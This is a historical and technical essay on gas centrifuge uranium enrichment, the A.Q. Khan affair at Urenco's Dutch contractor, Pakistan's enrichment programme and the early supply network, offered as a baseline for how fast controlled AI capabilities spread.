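# The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of gas centrifuge technology, as a baseline for the spread of AI

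## How a gas centrifuge enriches uranium, and what makes one hard to build

The A.Q. Khan network was a group of engineers, traders and workshops in several countries that sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between the late 1980s and 2003. Its central figure was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. He left for Pakistan in 1975 with stolen design information. Pakistan used it to make the material for its first nuclear weapons, and the network later sold much of what Pakistan had learned.

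A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that partly separates the isotopes of uranium. Governments tried to keep the technology secret, so the dates of its spread give one measure of how long a controlled capability stays with the people who developed it. Developers of artificial intelligence also withhold some of their most capable systems, and policymakers ask how soon others will match them. Whether the centrifuge dates apply to AI depends on what made the centrifuge slow to copy, starting with its physics.

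### Isotopes and the spinning rotor

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3% is uranium-238, and the remaining 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons usually use about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

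The two isotopes react almost identically, so ordinary chemistry does little to separate them. Nearly every workable method exploits their small difference in mass instead (Krass 1983, *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*). Centrifuges work on gas, so plants first convert the uranium to uranium hexafluoride (UF6). Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so the two kinds of UF6 molecule, with molecular weights of 349 and 352, differ only in their uranium.

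In principle a tall room full of UF6 would separate itself a little, since the heavier molecules settle slightly towards the floor. Krass works this out for a room three metres high and finds an effect over a hundred times weaker than that of gaseous diffusion, the older industrial method, which pushes the gas through porous barriers. A rotor replaces gravity with an acceleration hundreds of thousands of times stronger. Once the gas has settled, its density at the wall exceeds its density on the axis by a factor of exp(Mv²/2RT), where M is the molecular weight, v the speed of the wall, R the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. Dividing the factor for the heavy molecule by the factor for the light one gives the radial separation factor:

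α₀ = exp(ΔM·v²/2RT)

For UF6, the mass difference ΔM is 0.003 kg per mole, and at 300 K (27°C) 2RT is about 4,990 joules per mole. A wall speed of 300 metres per second therefore gives an exponent of 270/4,990, or 0.054, and a separation factor of about 1.06. At 500 metres per second the exponent is 0.150 and the factor is about 1.16, so the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is 16% higher on the axis than at the wall. The ideal separation factor for gaseous diffusion is 1.0043. Much of centrifuge engineering is aimed at spinning faster because the separation factor grows exponentially with the square of the wall speed.

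At these speeds the pressure at the wall is some 40 million times the pressure at the centre, so almost no gas remains on the axis to draw off. Designers solve this problem with a countercurrent flow, in which one layer of gas moves along the wall towards one end of the rotor and a second layer, slightly further in, moves back towards the other. The two layers exchange molecules along the rotor, and the light isotope accumulates at one end and the heavy isotope at the other. Fixed scoops at the ends collect the two streams. In Krass's hypothetical example, the circulation turns a radial factor of about 1.15 into an overall factor of 1.51. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives 1.2 to 1.5 as the typical range for real machines.

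### Cascades and separative work

Even 1.5 is a small step. If that is the factor between a machine's two output streams, the machine enriches natural uranium from 0.71% to about 0.87%. A centrifuge also holds a few grams of gas at most and passes only milligrams per second, because UF6 turns solid if the pressure at the wall rises too far, and solid deposits unbalance the rotor and wreck it. Engineers therefore connect machines in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow. A centrifuge cascade can reach weapons-grade material in a few dozen stages, while Krass puts the number for gaseous diffusion at over 3,500.

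To compare machines and plants, the industry uses separative work, which combines how much material a plant processes with how far it separates it. The physicist Paul Dirac derived the function behind it. For uranium in which the fraction x is uranium-235, the value function is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

and the separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

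ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and the result is in separative work units (SWU). If a plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, a kilogram of reactor fuel at 3.5% takes about 4.3 SWU, and a kilogram at 90% takes about 193.

Dirac also found the most that a single centrifuge can do in a given time:

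ΔU_max = (π/2)·L·ρD·(ΔM·v²/2RT)²

L is the length of the rotor, and ρD (density times diffusion coefficient) is a property of the gas. Output thus rises in proportion to length and, in theory, with the fourth power of wall speed. Wood and colleagues note that in practice it rises with something closer to the square of wall speed. To increase output, a designer has to make the rotor longer or spin it faster, and each change creates its own engineering problems.

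### What makes the rotor difficult

*Review of the gas centrifuge until 1962. Part I* divides the subject into the physics of separation inside the rotor and the means of spinning a rotor at very high speed. Theorists had worked out most of the separation physics by the early 1940s, but finding a way to spin a rotor that fast took much longer.

A spinning cylinder stretches its own wall. For a thin wall the stress is ρv², with ρ now standing for the density of the wall material, whatever the radius. The rotor bursts when that stress reaches the material's tensile strength σ, so

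v_max = √(σ/ρ)

A rotor material's strength therefore has to be judged relative to its density. The high-strength steel in Krass's list is over three times as strong as the aluminium alloy but nearly three times as dense, so its bursting speed is only 30 metres per second higher. The table gives Krass's bursting speeds and the separation factor calculated for each from the formula above.

| Rotor material | Bursting speed (m/s) | Radial separation factor at that speed, 300 K |
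|---|---|---|
| Aluminium alloy | 425 | 1.11 |
| High-strength steel | 455 | 1.13 |
| Maraging steel | 525 | 1.18 |
| Glass fibre and resin | 600 | 1.24 |
| Carbon fibre and resin | 700 | 1.34 |

Working machines run below these speeds to leave a margin. The ranking still explains why governments put export controls on maraging steel, a very strong alloy also used in aerospace, and why later designers turned to carbon fibre.

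Length causes a different problem because a long rotor, like a plucked string, has natural bending frequencies. If it spins at one of them, the vibration can grow until the machine destroys itself. Short rotors, called subcritical, stay below the first such frequency. Longer, supercritical rotors must pass through one or more of them on the way up to speed. One solution is to build the rotor from several short tubes joined by flexible bellows, which damp the vibration but must survive the same stresses as the tubes.

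A centrifuge also needs precise balancing, bearings with little wear or friction, and materials that resist UF6, which is highly corrosive, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How a Centrifuge Works*. The rotor has to spin in a high vacuum. The gas flow needs careful design too. According to Krass, engineers could improve it only by trial and error until they had computer programs that solved the equations.

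The machines must also be connected into a cascade, a task that engineers took seriously early on. In 1960 Union Carbide, which ran the US government's diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, studied the centrifuge for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified US records, released the study. Union Carbide's engineers expected the cascade to account for an important part of the time a new programme would need, but they regarded it as a problem of plant design and process control that a competent team could solve. They knew of nobody who had successfully run even two connected machines, although Waters (2003), in *The American Gas Centrifuge*, records a two-machine test in 1941 that apparently succeeded.

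### Hidden plants and converted plants

Two properties of the centrifuge worry inspectors more than any others, and both follow from the physics above.

The first is that a plant emits very little that an outsider can detect. In 2008, Wood and colleagues put its power use at about 160 watts per square metre of floor, comparable to a food services facility, against 10,000 for gaseous diffusion. That is too little for infrared imaging to pick out. Most of the pipework runs below atmospheric pressure, so little gas escapes. Instruments can detect the traces that do escape only within a few kilometres, so an inspector would already have to know roughly where the plant was. The building can look like any other used for light industry. Union Carbide's earlier study had estimated that a small plant would need four megawatts, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for diffusion, and had called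 it "difficult to detect, especially in an industrial country".

Better centrifuges make a plant even easier to hide because it needs fewer of them. According to Krass, by 1983 a few hundred modern centrifuges on a few thousand square metres of floor could enrich enough uranium for several weapons a year. It takes thousands of the older, weaker machines that Pakistan copied to produce the same amount.

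The other worry is that a country could convert a cascade from making reactor fuel to making weapons material, since both use the same centrifuges. Of the 193 SWU needed to make a kilogram of 90% uranium, roughly 70% go into getting from the natural level to 3.5%. A country with a stock of reactor-grade UF6 has therefore already done most of the work, and has done it legally if the plant is under IAEA inspection. A centrifuge cascade also settles into a new pattern of enrichment quickly, because each machine holds so little gas. Krass estimates that this takes about two and a half minutes in a commercial centrifuge cascade, and at least a year in a diffusion plant making weapons-grade material.

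The speed of a real conversion is less certain. Wood and colleagues say that a fuel plant could begin turning its own product into HEU within days. Krass, writing a quarter of a century earlier, was more cautious. He thought the operators would have to stop the machines, clean them out and take them back up through the dangerous frequencies, which would take time and perhaps destroy some rotors. He still ranked the centrifuge among the techniques easiest to misuse, both in an existing plant and in a secret one built for the purpose. The later estimate probably deserves more weight because it could draw on decades of operating experience, but it too is an analysis of what a state could do, and no state had yet tried it.

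Scale makes the problem worse. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant that fuels a single commercial reactor could make HEU for dozens of weapons a year. IAEA safeguards cannot physically stop that, but they are meant to detect it early enough for other governments to react. Goldston, Walker and Glaser's *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* describes commercial plants as a substantial challenge to that goal. The centrifuge would also be hard to give up, because the same features that make it useful for weapons make it the cheapest way to produce reactor fuel.

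### Beams, Steenbeck and Zippe

Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston proposed separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919. Experimenters in three countries then failed for more than a decade because convection kept remixing the gas. In 1934 Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated the isotopes of chlorine by putting the rotor in a vacuum, which kept its temperature even.

The centrifuge was an early favourite for enriching uranium in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. In 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012). Waters reports that one machine ran for 93 days. A larger one, which weighed about a tonne and a half and ran off a steam turbine, had a capacity of about 1 SWU a year, but it failed during tests for reasons nobody established. The project dropped the method in January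 1944.

Historians disagree about why. Wood and colleagues blame the lack of reliable high-speed bearings. In *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, Kemp (2009) describes a country that led in centrifuge design and then abandoned the technology while it was still immature. In a later history, which Wellerstein summarises, Kemp argues that engineers had invented most of the eventual remedies around 1900, so a working centrifuge was within reach during the war, but Beams never found the right design. The two explanations are compatible. The bearings were missing, but making them required no new science. If that is right, the world lacked a handful of design ideas in 1944, which are harder to guard than factories.

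After the war, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian specialists to work on its bomb programme. At an institute in Sukhumi, the German physicist Max Steenbeck led a group that included Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who arrived from a detention camp in 1946. The group made three changes to the centrifuge. They spun the rotor on the tip of a needle, with almost no friction. They used loose, lightly damped bearings that let it spin around its natural axis of balance, whereas Beams had tried to hold the axis still. They also drove the rotor with an electromagnetic field, as in an ordinary electric motor. In Kemp's judgement, these changes solved "essentially all the mechanical problems" of the wartime machines.

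The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956. Early the next year he briefed the AEC in Washington, and from 1958 to 1960 he rebuilt his machine at Beams's university in Virginia. It produced 0.45 SWU a year, less than half the output of the much larger wartime machine, but it used less than ten watts, and its scoops moved the gas from machine to machine without external pumps. His progress reports, which included diagrams and photographs, seem to have been unclassified.

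Some of the best early evidence on how hard the centrifuge was to copy comes from a project that began in 1960, when the AEC hired Union Carbide to build on Zippe's design. By Kemp's account, which the National Security Archive relays, a team of no more than 15 people learned within 15 months to make every component in-house and ran a working cascade. That was remarkably quick, but the company already ran a diffusion plant, knew how to handle UF6 and could buy from American industry. A country without those advantages would have much more to learn and build, and only the records of actual programmes can show how much each obstacle matters there.

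### From open research to Urenco

By 1960 American officials saw that the centrifuge could help other countries build bombs, and they began to classify it, but they were late. The AEC believed that West Germany had the most extensive centrifuge programme in the world. German and Dutch work was unclassified, and Brazil had already bought some machines. Wellerstein remarks that secrecy in the United States alone would have restricted American scientists and left Europeans free to carry on. American officials therefore looked for ways to persuade the Dutch and the Germans to classify their work too.

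The Europeans had a commercial motive. Jack Boureston suggests in Nuclear Engineering International that they feared depending on the United States, then a near-monopoly supplier, for the enriched uranium their power reactors needed. On 4 March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to develop the centrifuge together and sell enrichment through joint companies. The treaty came into force on 19 July 1971, and the three national partners founded Urenco that year.

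The full text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), shows that the signatories had considered proliferation. Article V binds them to common rules on secrecy. A joint committee must agree unanimously before anyone transfers information, grants a licence or exports equipment outside the three countries. Under Article VI, the governments promise that nothing from the collaboration will help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and that the joint companies will not produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) points out that the three states were responsible for protecting the technology. The rules governed deliberate transfers, but preventing theft depended on the security at each company and contractor, including Khan's employer.

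Urenco's centrifuges improved greatly under this arrangement. According to Boureston, its early aluminium and steel models gave 1 SWU a year or less, and by 2004 its carbon-fibre machines were approaching 100. The Americans, who preferred much larger centrifuges, reached more than 300. The technology that leaked in the 1970s was close to the bottom of this range, but it was still good enough to enrich uranium for weapons.

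### The P-1 and the P-2

Pakistan's first two centrifuge types, the P-1 and P-2, were copied or adapted from early Urenco designs. Inspectors later found the same machines in Libya and called them the L-1 and L-2. A table in Arms Control Wonk's *P3 and P4 Centrifuge Data* (2007) lists the P-1 with an aluminium rotor and an output of 1 to 3 SWU a year, and the P-2 with a maraging steel rotor, a considerably higher speed and an output of about 5 SWU a year.

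The P-2 fairly clearly derives from the G-2, a German machine with two rotor segments, but sources disagree about the origin of the P-1. A Dutch government investigation between 1975 and 1980 concluded that Pakistan had copied a Dutch centrifuge called CNOR or SNOR, and the 2007 table agrees. Before 1992, however, Western intelligence agencies certified that Pakistan had built two German machines, the G-1 and the G-2. Boureston reports that the IAEA identified the P-1 with the G-1 in 2004, and that people close to Urenco described it as a simple machine without bellows. Other analysts who looked at the centrifuges Iran had obtained thought the rotor had several segments, and suggested that the design was either the G-2 or a four-segment Dutch model, the M-4.

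The bellows are the best clue to the P-1's origin. ISIS (2008), the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, finds that the P-2's bellows are thinner and harder to make than the P-1's. If the P-1 has bellows, it cannot be the single-tube machine that the Urenco insiders described, and its design is more likely Dutch. Even the simpler of Pakistan's two designs would then be a supercritical centrifuge, with a jointed rotor that has to pass safely through at least one of the frequencies that can shake it apart.

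## What archives and court records show about Pakistan's acquisition of Urenco designs

The United States began trying to have European centrifuge work classified in 1960, twelve years before Khan took a job in the Dutch centrifuge industry. Some of the officials behind the effort doubted from the start that it would succeed.

### The secrecy agreement of 1960

Washington worried first about exports, and in 1954 it opposed a Brazilian attempt to buy West German centrifuges, according to the historian William Burr in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. Its concern had widened by December 1959, when C. L. Marshall, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification, warned that an unfriendly country such as China might one day get the technology on the open market. Two months later, his colleague Algie Wells told the State Department that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges.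 Both memoranda are in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

Philip Farley, who advised the Secretary of State on atomic energy, thought the Germans would hesitate to classify their centrifuge work suddenly, because their neighbours might suspect a weapons programme. The European Atomic Energy Community could impose secrecy instead, but then the French might see the results, and the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had not cleared them for such information. The AEC went ahead with talks anyway, and later in 1960 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to keep the technology secret. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* portrays the AEC chairman, John McCone, as a realist who knew that secrecy might fail but considered it "worth trying". Kleemans, who studies secrecy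 in Cold War physics, notes that the relationship had reversed since 1946, when the Dutch asked the Americans for classified nuclear information.

In 1965 the AEC's next chairman, Glenn Seaborg, reported that the informal agreement was still in place but that the Germans strongly opposed making it formal. AEC staff had argued in 1960 that classification could protect only the latest advances, so governments would also have to control exports of machines and trade in uranium.

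On 25 January 2006, the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, debated the Khan affair. Economic affairs minister Laurens Jan Brinkhorst told members that centrifuge technology had not been secret until the early 1970s and that nobody had seen it as a proliferation threat before then. The American papers contradict both claims. The Dutch government had known of the American concern since 1960, which makes its handling of Khan harder to excuse.

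### Khan at FDO, 1972 to 1975

Khan moved to Europe in 1961, took an engineering degree at Delft in 1967 and finished a doctorate in metallurgy at Leuven in 1972. That May he joined FDO, an engineering laboratory that did contract work for UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco. According to *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. He had no official clearance, but FDO agreed to the visit, and he went back many times.

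The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs rated Khan's post, which involved studies of metals, as low-sensitivity, so the domestic security service, the BVD, ran only a simple administrative check. It found nothing against him. The interior minister explained this to a parliamentary committee, whose account is in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979).

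FDO then gave him work well above that level. British officials kept a file on the affair, which an archival research site summarises in *Part 1*. In one passage, the officials attribute the lapse to a misunderstanding and say Khan was cleared only to "restricted" when FDO asked him to work on secret Urenco documents. In another, they describe him as cleared to "secret" and blame a Dutch security officer, who had failed to tell the Urenco partners' joint committee about him and had to retire. The two accounts are not fully consistent, but in both Khan reached secret material without the committee's approval.

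Commercial haste also gave Khan access to design data, according to a veteran of the programme. He told Nuclear Engineering International that UCN was "in a hurry" to set up the German G-2 centrifuge in the Netherlands soon after the Treaty of Almelo, and that Khan saw a great deal of design data as a result. In the autumn of 1974, Khan spent 16 days at Almelo translating documents on the German machine into Dutch. Laufer adds that nobody supervised him. Khan also spent several days in a part of the site called the "brain box", and staff saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. FDO let him take papers home to translate in the evenings, with help from his wife.

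Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, said that Khan asked him in mid-1975 to come to Khan's house and photograph centrifuge drawings. Veerman also said he was offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once. By then officials had noticed that Khan was unusually curious about certain parts of the project. A security officer at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had him taken off centrifuge work, which Laufer dates to October. The BVD investigated him a second time but could not establish that he had obtained anything vital. In December 1975 Khan went to Pakistan on leave and did not come back.

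The BVD interviewed Veerman on 9 September 1976, according to *Beslissing op klacht*, the Dutch interior ministry's 2022 ruling on a complaint he had made. The BVD did not speak to him again until July 1979. Veerman told police that FDO had wanted the letters Khan had sent him and, when he refused to hand them over, had told him to burn them or throw them away. He eventually gave them to the BVD. FDO dismissed him, and in 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded that his warnings were the reason.

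### Planned theft or a lucky opening

Investigators have never agreed on what Khan took with him. Laufer lists copied blueprints for centrifuges and other components, and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Brinkhorst said in the 2006 debate that Khan had "probably" taken no blueprints, only contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge about them. Farah Karimi, a member of parliament, objected that inspectors had since found drawings in Iran that seemed to match. Brinkhorst replied that no sign of stolen blueprints had come to light since 1979. But Pakistani accounts describe physicists examining drawings that Khan brought home. Pakistan's centrifuges also resemble Urenco's so closely that he must have taken detailed design information, whether as copies, photographs or notes.

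Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes the public finding of the 1979 Dutch inquiry, which could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them to a foreign power, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained information through him. The government gave parliament an edited version of the report in 1980. It released the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) on 22 December 2005, after removing names and details of suppliers. According to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, a secret Dutch report of July 1979 noted that Khan also had access to the 4-M, a later Dutch design that the public version left out. The 4-M is evidently the four-segment machine that some analysts recognised in the P-1, so its omission helps explain why the P-1's origin has been hard to settle.

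Khan's behaviour in 1972 is consistent with his having come to FDO as a spy. He was inside the enrichment plant within a week, and Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence soon began to watch him because he was asking technical questions unrelated to his work. Pakistan had decided to seek nuclear weapons at about the same time. But Khan may have been an ordinary employee until India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, and only then exploited the access that Dutch carelessness had already given him. British officials saw no grounds for believing that he collected information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974, and *Part 1* also leans towards the view that he started later.

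The order of events favours the second reading. According to Laufer, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in September 1974, four months after the Indian test, to offer his services. He would have had less need to introduce himself if he had already been working for Pakistan. He also could not have planned on the clearance mistake. His employer consented to the 1972 visits, which had some connection with his job. His early questions count against him, but curiosity alone is weak evidence of a plan.

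From September 1974 onward, however, the two readings hardly differ. Khan had probably already written to Bhutto when he began translating the German documents. In August 1975, four months before Khan left FDO, S. A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. Pakistan was already buying from Urenco's suppliers, and Khan is the most likely source of their names.

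British officials had reason to dwell on Dutch failings, since Britain co-owned Urenco and was an injured party. But British and Dutch accounts agree that security checks were meant to show whether a person could keep state secrets, and that nobody used them to ask whether his home country might want a particular technology. Officials in the mid-1970s may not even have thought of Pakistan as a proliferation risk.

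### The trial and the missing file

Dutch prosecutors did not act until 1979, after a German television report had made the affair public and Pakistan's enrichment project had come to light. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister in 2006, defended the delay, saying that suspicion alone had not been enough to prosecute and adding that Veerman had never spoken to the public prosecutor. The case they brought was fairly narrow. In 1981 a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives described Khan as suspected of acts intended to obtain secret centrifuge data, an offence that prosecutors can prove without showing that he obtained any.

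On 14 November 1983 a court in Amsterdam convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. In 1985 an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had sent the summons to an address where he was not living. The appeal judges did not rule on whether he was guilty. (Donner placed their decision in 1983, which is almost certainly a slip, since the verdict itself came in the middle of November that year.)

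Prosecutors considered a second trial and closed the case in 1986. Pakistan would not extradite Khan, and prosecutors had no reliable address for a new summons and could not obtain any of the papers he had taken. Krista van Velzen, a member of parliament, pointed out in 2006 that he had returned to the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission.

Ruud Lubbers, prime minister from 1982 to 1994, gave another explanation in 2005. He said that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone, and that during the Cold War he had assumed Washington had the final say on a prosecution, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Laufer's chronology also says that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, so that they could follow his activities. The US State Department declined to discuss the matter, according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan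 report* (2005), and Donner said that a search of his ministry's files had found no American influence. A former prime minister's memory deserves some weight, but the claim remains unproven without a document to support it.

The criminal file might have settled some of these points, but it no longer exists. Donner thought court archivists had probably destroyed it in the 1990s, under disposal rules from 1937, without recording that they had. Only the hearing record and the judgment survive.

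### What Pakistan still had to find

Khan first worked for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) and quickly quarrelled with it. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him control of enrichment, and on 31 July he founded the Engineering Research Laboratories, which built its plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The laboratory was later renamed Khan Research Laboratories (KRL).

Khan had designs and a list of suppliers, but the designs had gaps, so he wrote from Pakistan to former colleagues and contractors, sometimes through intermediaries, to ask for more centrifuge information. Pakistani accounts give other scientists much of the credit for the first machines. The PAEC had begun enrichment work in 1974, before Khan returned. In 1976 it asked G. D. Alam, a theoretical physicist, to examine the drawings and parts Khan had brought, and Alam found them incorrect and incomplete. Alam's own group is said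 to have had a centrifuge spinning by April of that year, before Khan had a laboratory. Alam and the mathematician Tasneem Shah then joined Khan and worked through the equations for the P-1. These accounts may understate Khan's contribution, because Alam broke with him in 1981 and the PAEC was his rival. It is still believable that other scientists deserve much of the credit, because a team with faulty drawings of such a difficult machine would have needed people who could redo the calculations.

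Pakistan got parts for its centrifuges from Europe. *The Khan Affair* (US Embassy The Hague, 1980) relays press reports that Van Doorne Transmissie, a Dutch transmission maker, supplied 6,200 steel tubes. The Dutch government's report put the number at 6,500. The first order came through the Pakistani embassy in Bonn in 1976, nearly two years before Pakistan enriched any uranium. Bhutto's government was therefore buying parts for a whole plant while its engineers were still trying to get a single centrifuge to work.

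The sale also showed how little the export rules covered. Dutch officials said the company had kept exporting after spoken and written warnings. Its manager answered that the tubes were common goods that anyone could order, and that the firm had not learned it needed a licence until September 1979, when customs officers at Schiphol airport sent back about 300 tubes. An official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs admitted to the embassy that the Netherlands did not generally require licences for steel tubing. It expected traders to recognise a possible nuclear use and apply for a licence. Dutch investigators later checked Urenco's suppliers and prosecuted one company and one individual. One was acquitted in 1984 and the other convicted.

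Pakistan also needed UF6, which the drawings from Almelo did not show how to make. *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, relates Khan's account of how Pakistan got it from China. Khan met Chinese nuclear officials when he attended Mao Zedong's funeral in September 1976 and told them about the technology he had stolen. Pakistan later used that technology to help China build an enrichment plant, and China supplied UF6 in return.

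The P-2 followed in the mid-1980s. Laufer writes that it can spin twice as fast as the P-1, which is hard to reconcile with the bursting speeds of the two rotor materials. From 1987, Khan's staff published technical papers on maraging steel centrifuges that included details American and European governments would normally have classified. The change of model left Khan with surplus P-1 parts, which he later sold abroad. Western intelligence agencies estimated before 1992 that Pakistan's mix of centrifuges could produce 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year. At about 193 SWU per kilogram, that is enough for roughly 47 to 78 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year.

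### Three dates

Laufer dates Pakistan's first enrichment to 4 April 1978. He describes Pakistan's centrifuges that year as working prototypes, so the enrichment probably took place in a laboratory rather than a production plant.

The first working cascade is harder to date. According to Laufer's chronology, American intelligence learned by April 1979 of a "recently commissioned" plant at Kahuta. But Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, also from 1979, describes the plant as still under construction. Both could be true if Khan's engineers started one cascade while builders worked on the rest. The plant was operating by May 1981, when President Zia ul-Haq named the laboratory after Khan, so the first cascade most likely ran between 1979 and early 1981.

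There is also no firm date for Pakistan's first weapons-grade uranium. Laufer says only that Pakistan had made enough HEU for a weapon by the mid-1980s. It must have made the first small quantity earlier, though presumably after the plant began operating.

| Step | Best date | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Khan leaves FDO | 15 December 1975 | Firm as to the year; the day comes from Laufer |
| Khan's laboratory founded | 31 July 1976 | Laufer |
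| First enrichment | 4 April 1978 | Laufer; probably prototype machines |
| First working cascade | 1979 to early 1981 | Inferred from conflicting accounts |
| First weapons-grade uranium | Early to mid-1980s | Inferred; no exact date |
| Enough HEU for one weapon | Mid-1980s | Laufer |

Khan enriched a little uranium less than two and a half years after leaving the Netherlands. Pakistan then took roughly twice as long, or longer, to accumulate enough for a bomb. The stolen designs helped most with the first stage. During the second, Pakistan had to make thousands of centrifuges and keep them running together.

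### Why the pressure was weak

The CIA and the US State Department realised only in 1978 that Pakistan was quickly building a centrifuge plant, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. Burr (2019) acknowledges in *Maintain Impediments* that it is less clear when and how they learned of Khan's spying.

In November 1978 the United States and Britain began secretly asking other governments to stop sales to Pakistan. The Dutch foreign minister, Chris van der Klaauw, promised full cooperation within days, though he worried that developing countries saw non-proliferation policy as discriminatory (US Embassy Netherlands' *US Demarche on Pakistani Reprocessing Plant* (1978)). American diplomats made about 300 approaches of this kind to other governments in three years. Khan's name does not appear in the telegrams that the National Security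 Archive (2011) published.

By then Pakistan had already enriched uranium. The Foreign Office papers in *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023) show that British diplomats wanted to block an order of inverters that year. They accepted that Pakistan could already make inverters itself and that delaying its programme might be the best they could achieve.

The United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in April 1979. Some officials discussed the "brutal" possibility that another country might destroy Pakistan's plants, according to the National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan's Lead Role in Pakistani "Shopping Expeditions"*. By September, staff at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency were "scratching our heads" about what to do next, according to declassified papers reported by DNA India. In November, Ambassador Gerard Smith asked senior British, French, Dutch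 and West German officials to take a harder line and found "little enthusiasm".

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan the following month, and Washington now needed Pakistan as an ally. CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials believed the Americans had accepted a Pakistani bomb. The National Security Archive concluded that other priorities "can and often do trump nonproliferation objectives" (quoted in Rediff, 2010). This explanation is persuasive for the 1980s, but it cannot account for the slow early response. The BVD interviewed Veerman in September 1976, well before the invasion, and then let the matter rest for almost three years.

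American intelligence had improved a good deal by July 1982, when President Reagan sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to meet Zia in secret. Walters told him that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's nuclear purchasing, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Reagan's officials also worried that publicity might endanger aid to Pakistan, a partner in the Afghan war. Two years later, customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, who was trying to smuggle out krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. Vaid accepted a plea bargain and the United States deported him, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015).

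## What trials, police reports and intelligence accounts show about the supply network

In January 1984, while Pakistan was still buying centrifuge parts for its own plant, Khan met a senior Libyan official and offered to sell him the technology. Libya declined, and later told IAEA inspectors that the official had thought the project too demanding for the country's scientists and industry. The IAEA's summary of its Libyan investigation, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), describes both the offer and Libya's explanation. Khan was therefore looking for buyers about three years before he found his first major customer, Iran, in 1987.

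### From buying to selling

By the mid-1980s Khan had spent ten years buying parts through European engineers and traders who knew which firms could make each part, and he had surplus P-1 centrifuges to sell. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes the export business as a slow extension of this import operation. Albright and Hinderstein think Khan wanted profit for himself and more work for his foreign partners, and that pan-Islamic feeling and resentment of Western nuclear controls also motivated him. In October 1990 a man who said he represented Khan offered Iraqi intelligence officers bomb designs and help with enrichment, and the officers concluded that the motive was money.

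The same man told the Iraqis that Khan could get whatever they needed from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. Dubai's free trade zone had few meaningful controls on goods passing through it. Most of the equipment that inspectors later found in Libya had come through Dubai, some of it more than once.

Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, handled much of the Dubai trade. He took over his family's company there in 1985 and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory, where he also got to know the European middlemen. The Royal Malaysia Police questioned him and published his account in *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). Tahir told them that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. He said the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases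 and was taken to a flat where Khan stayed when he visited Dubai.

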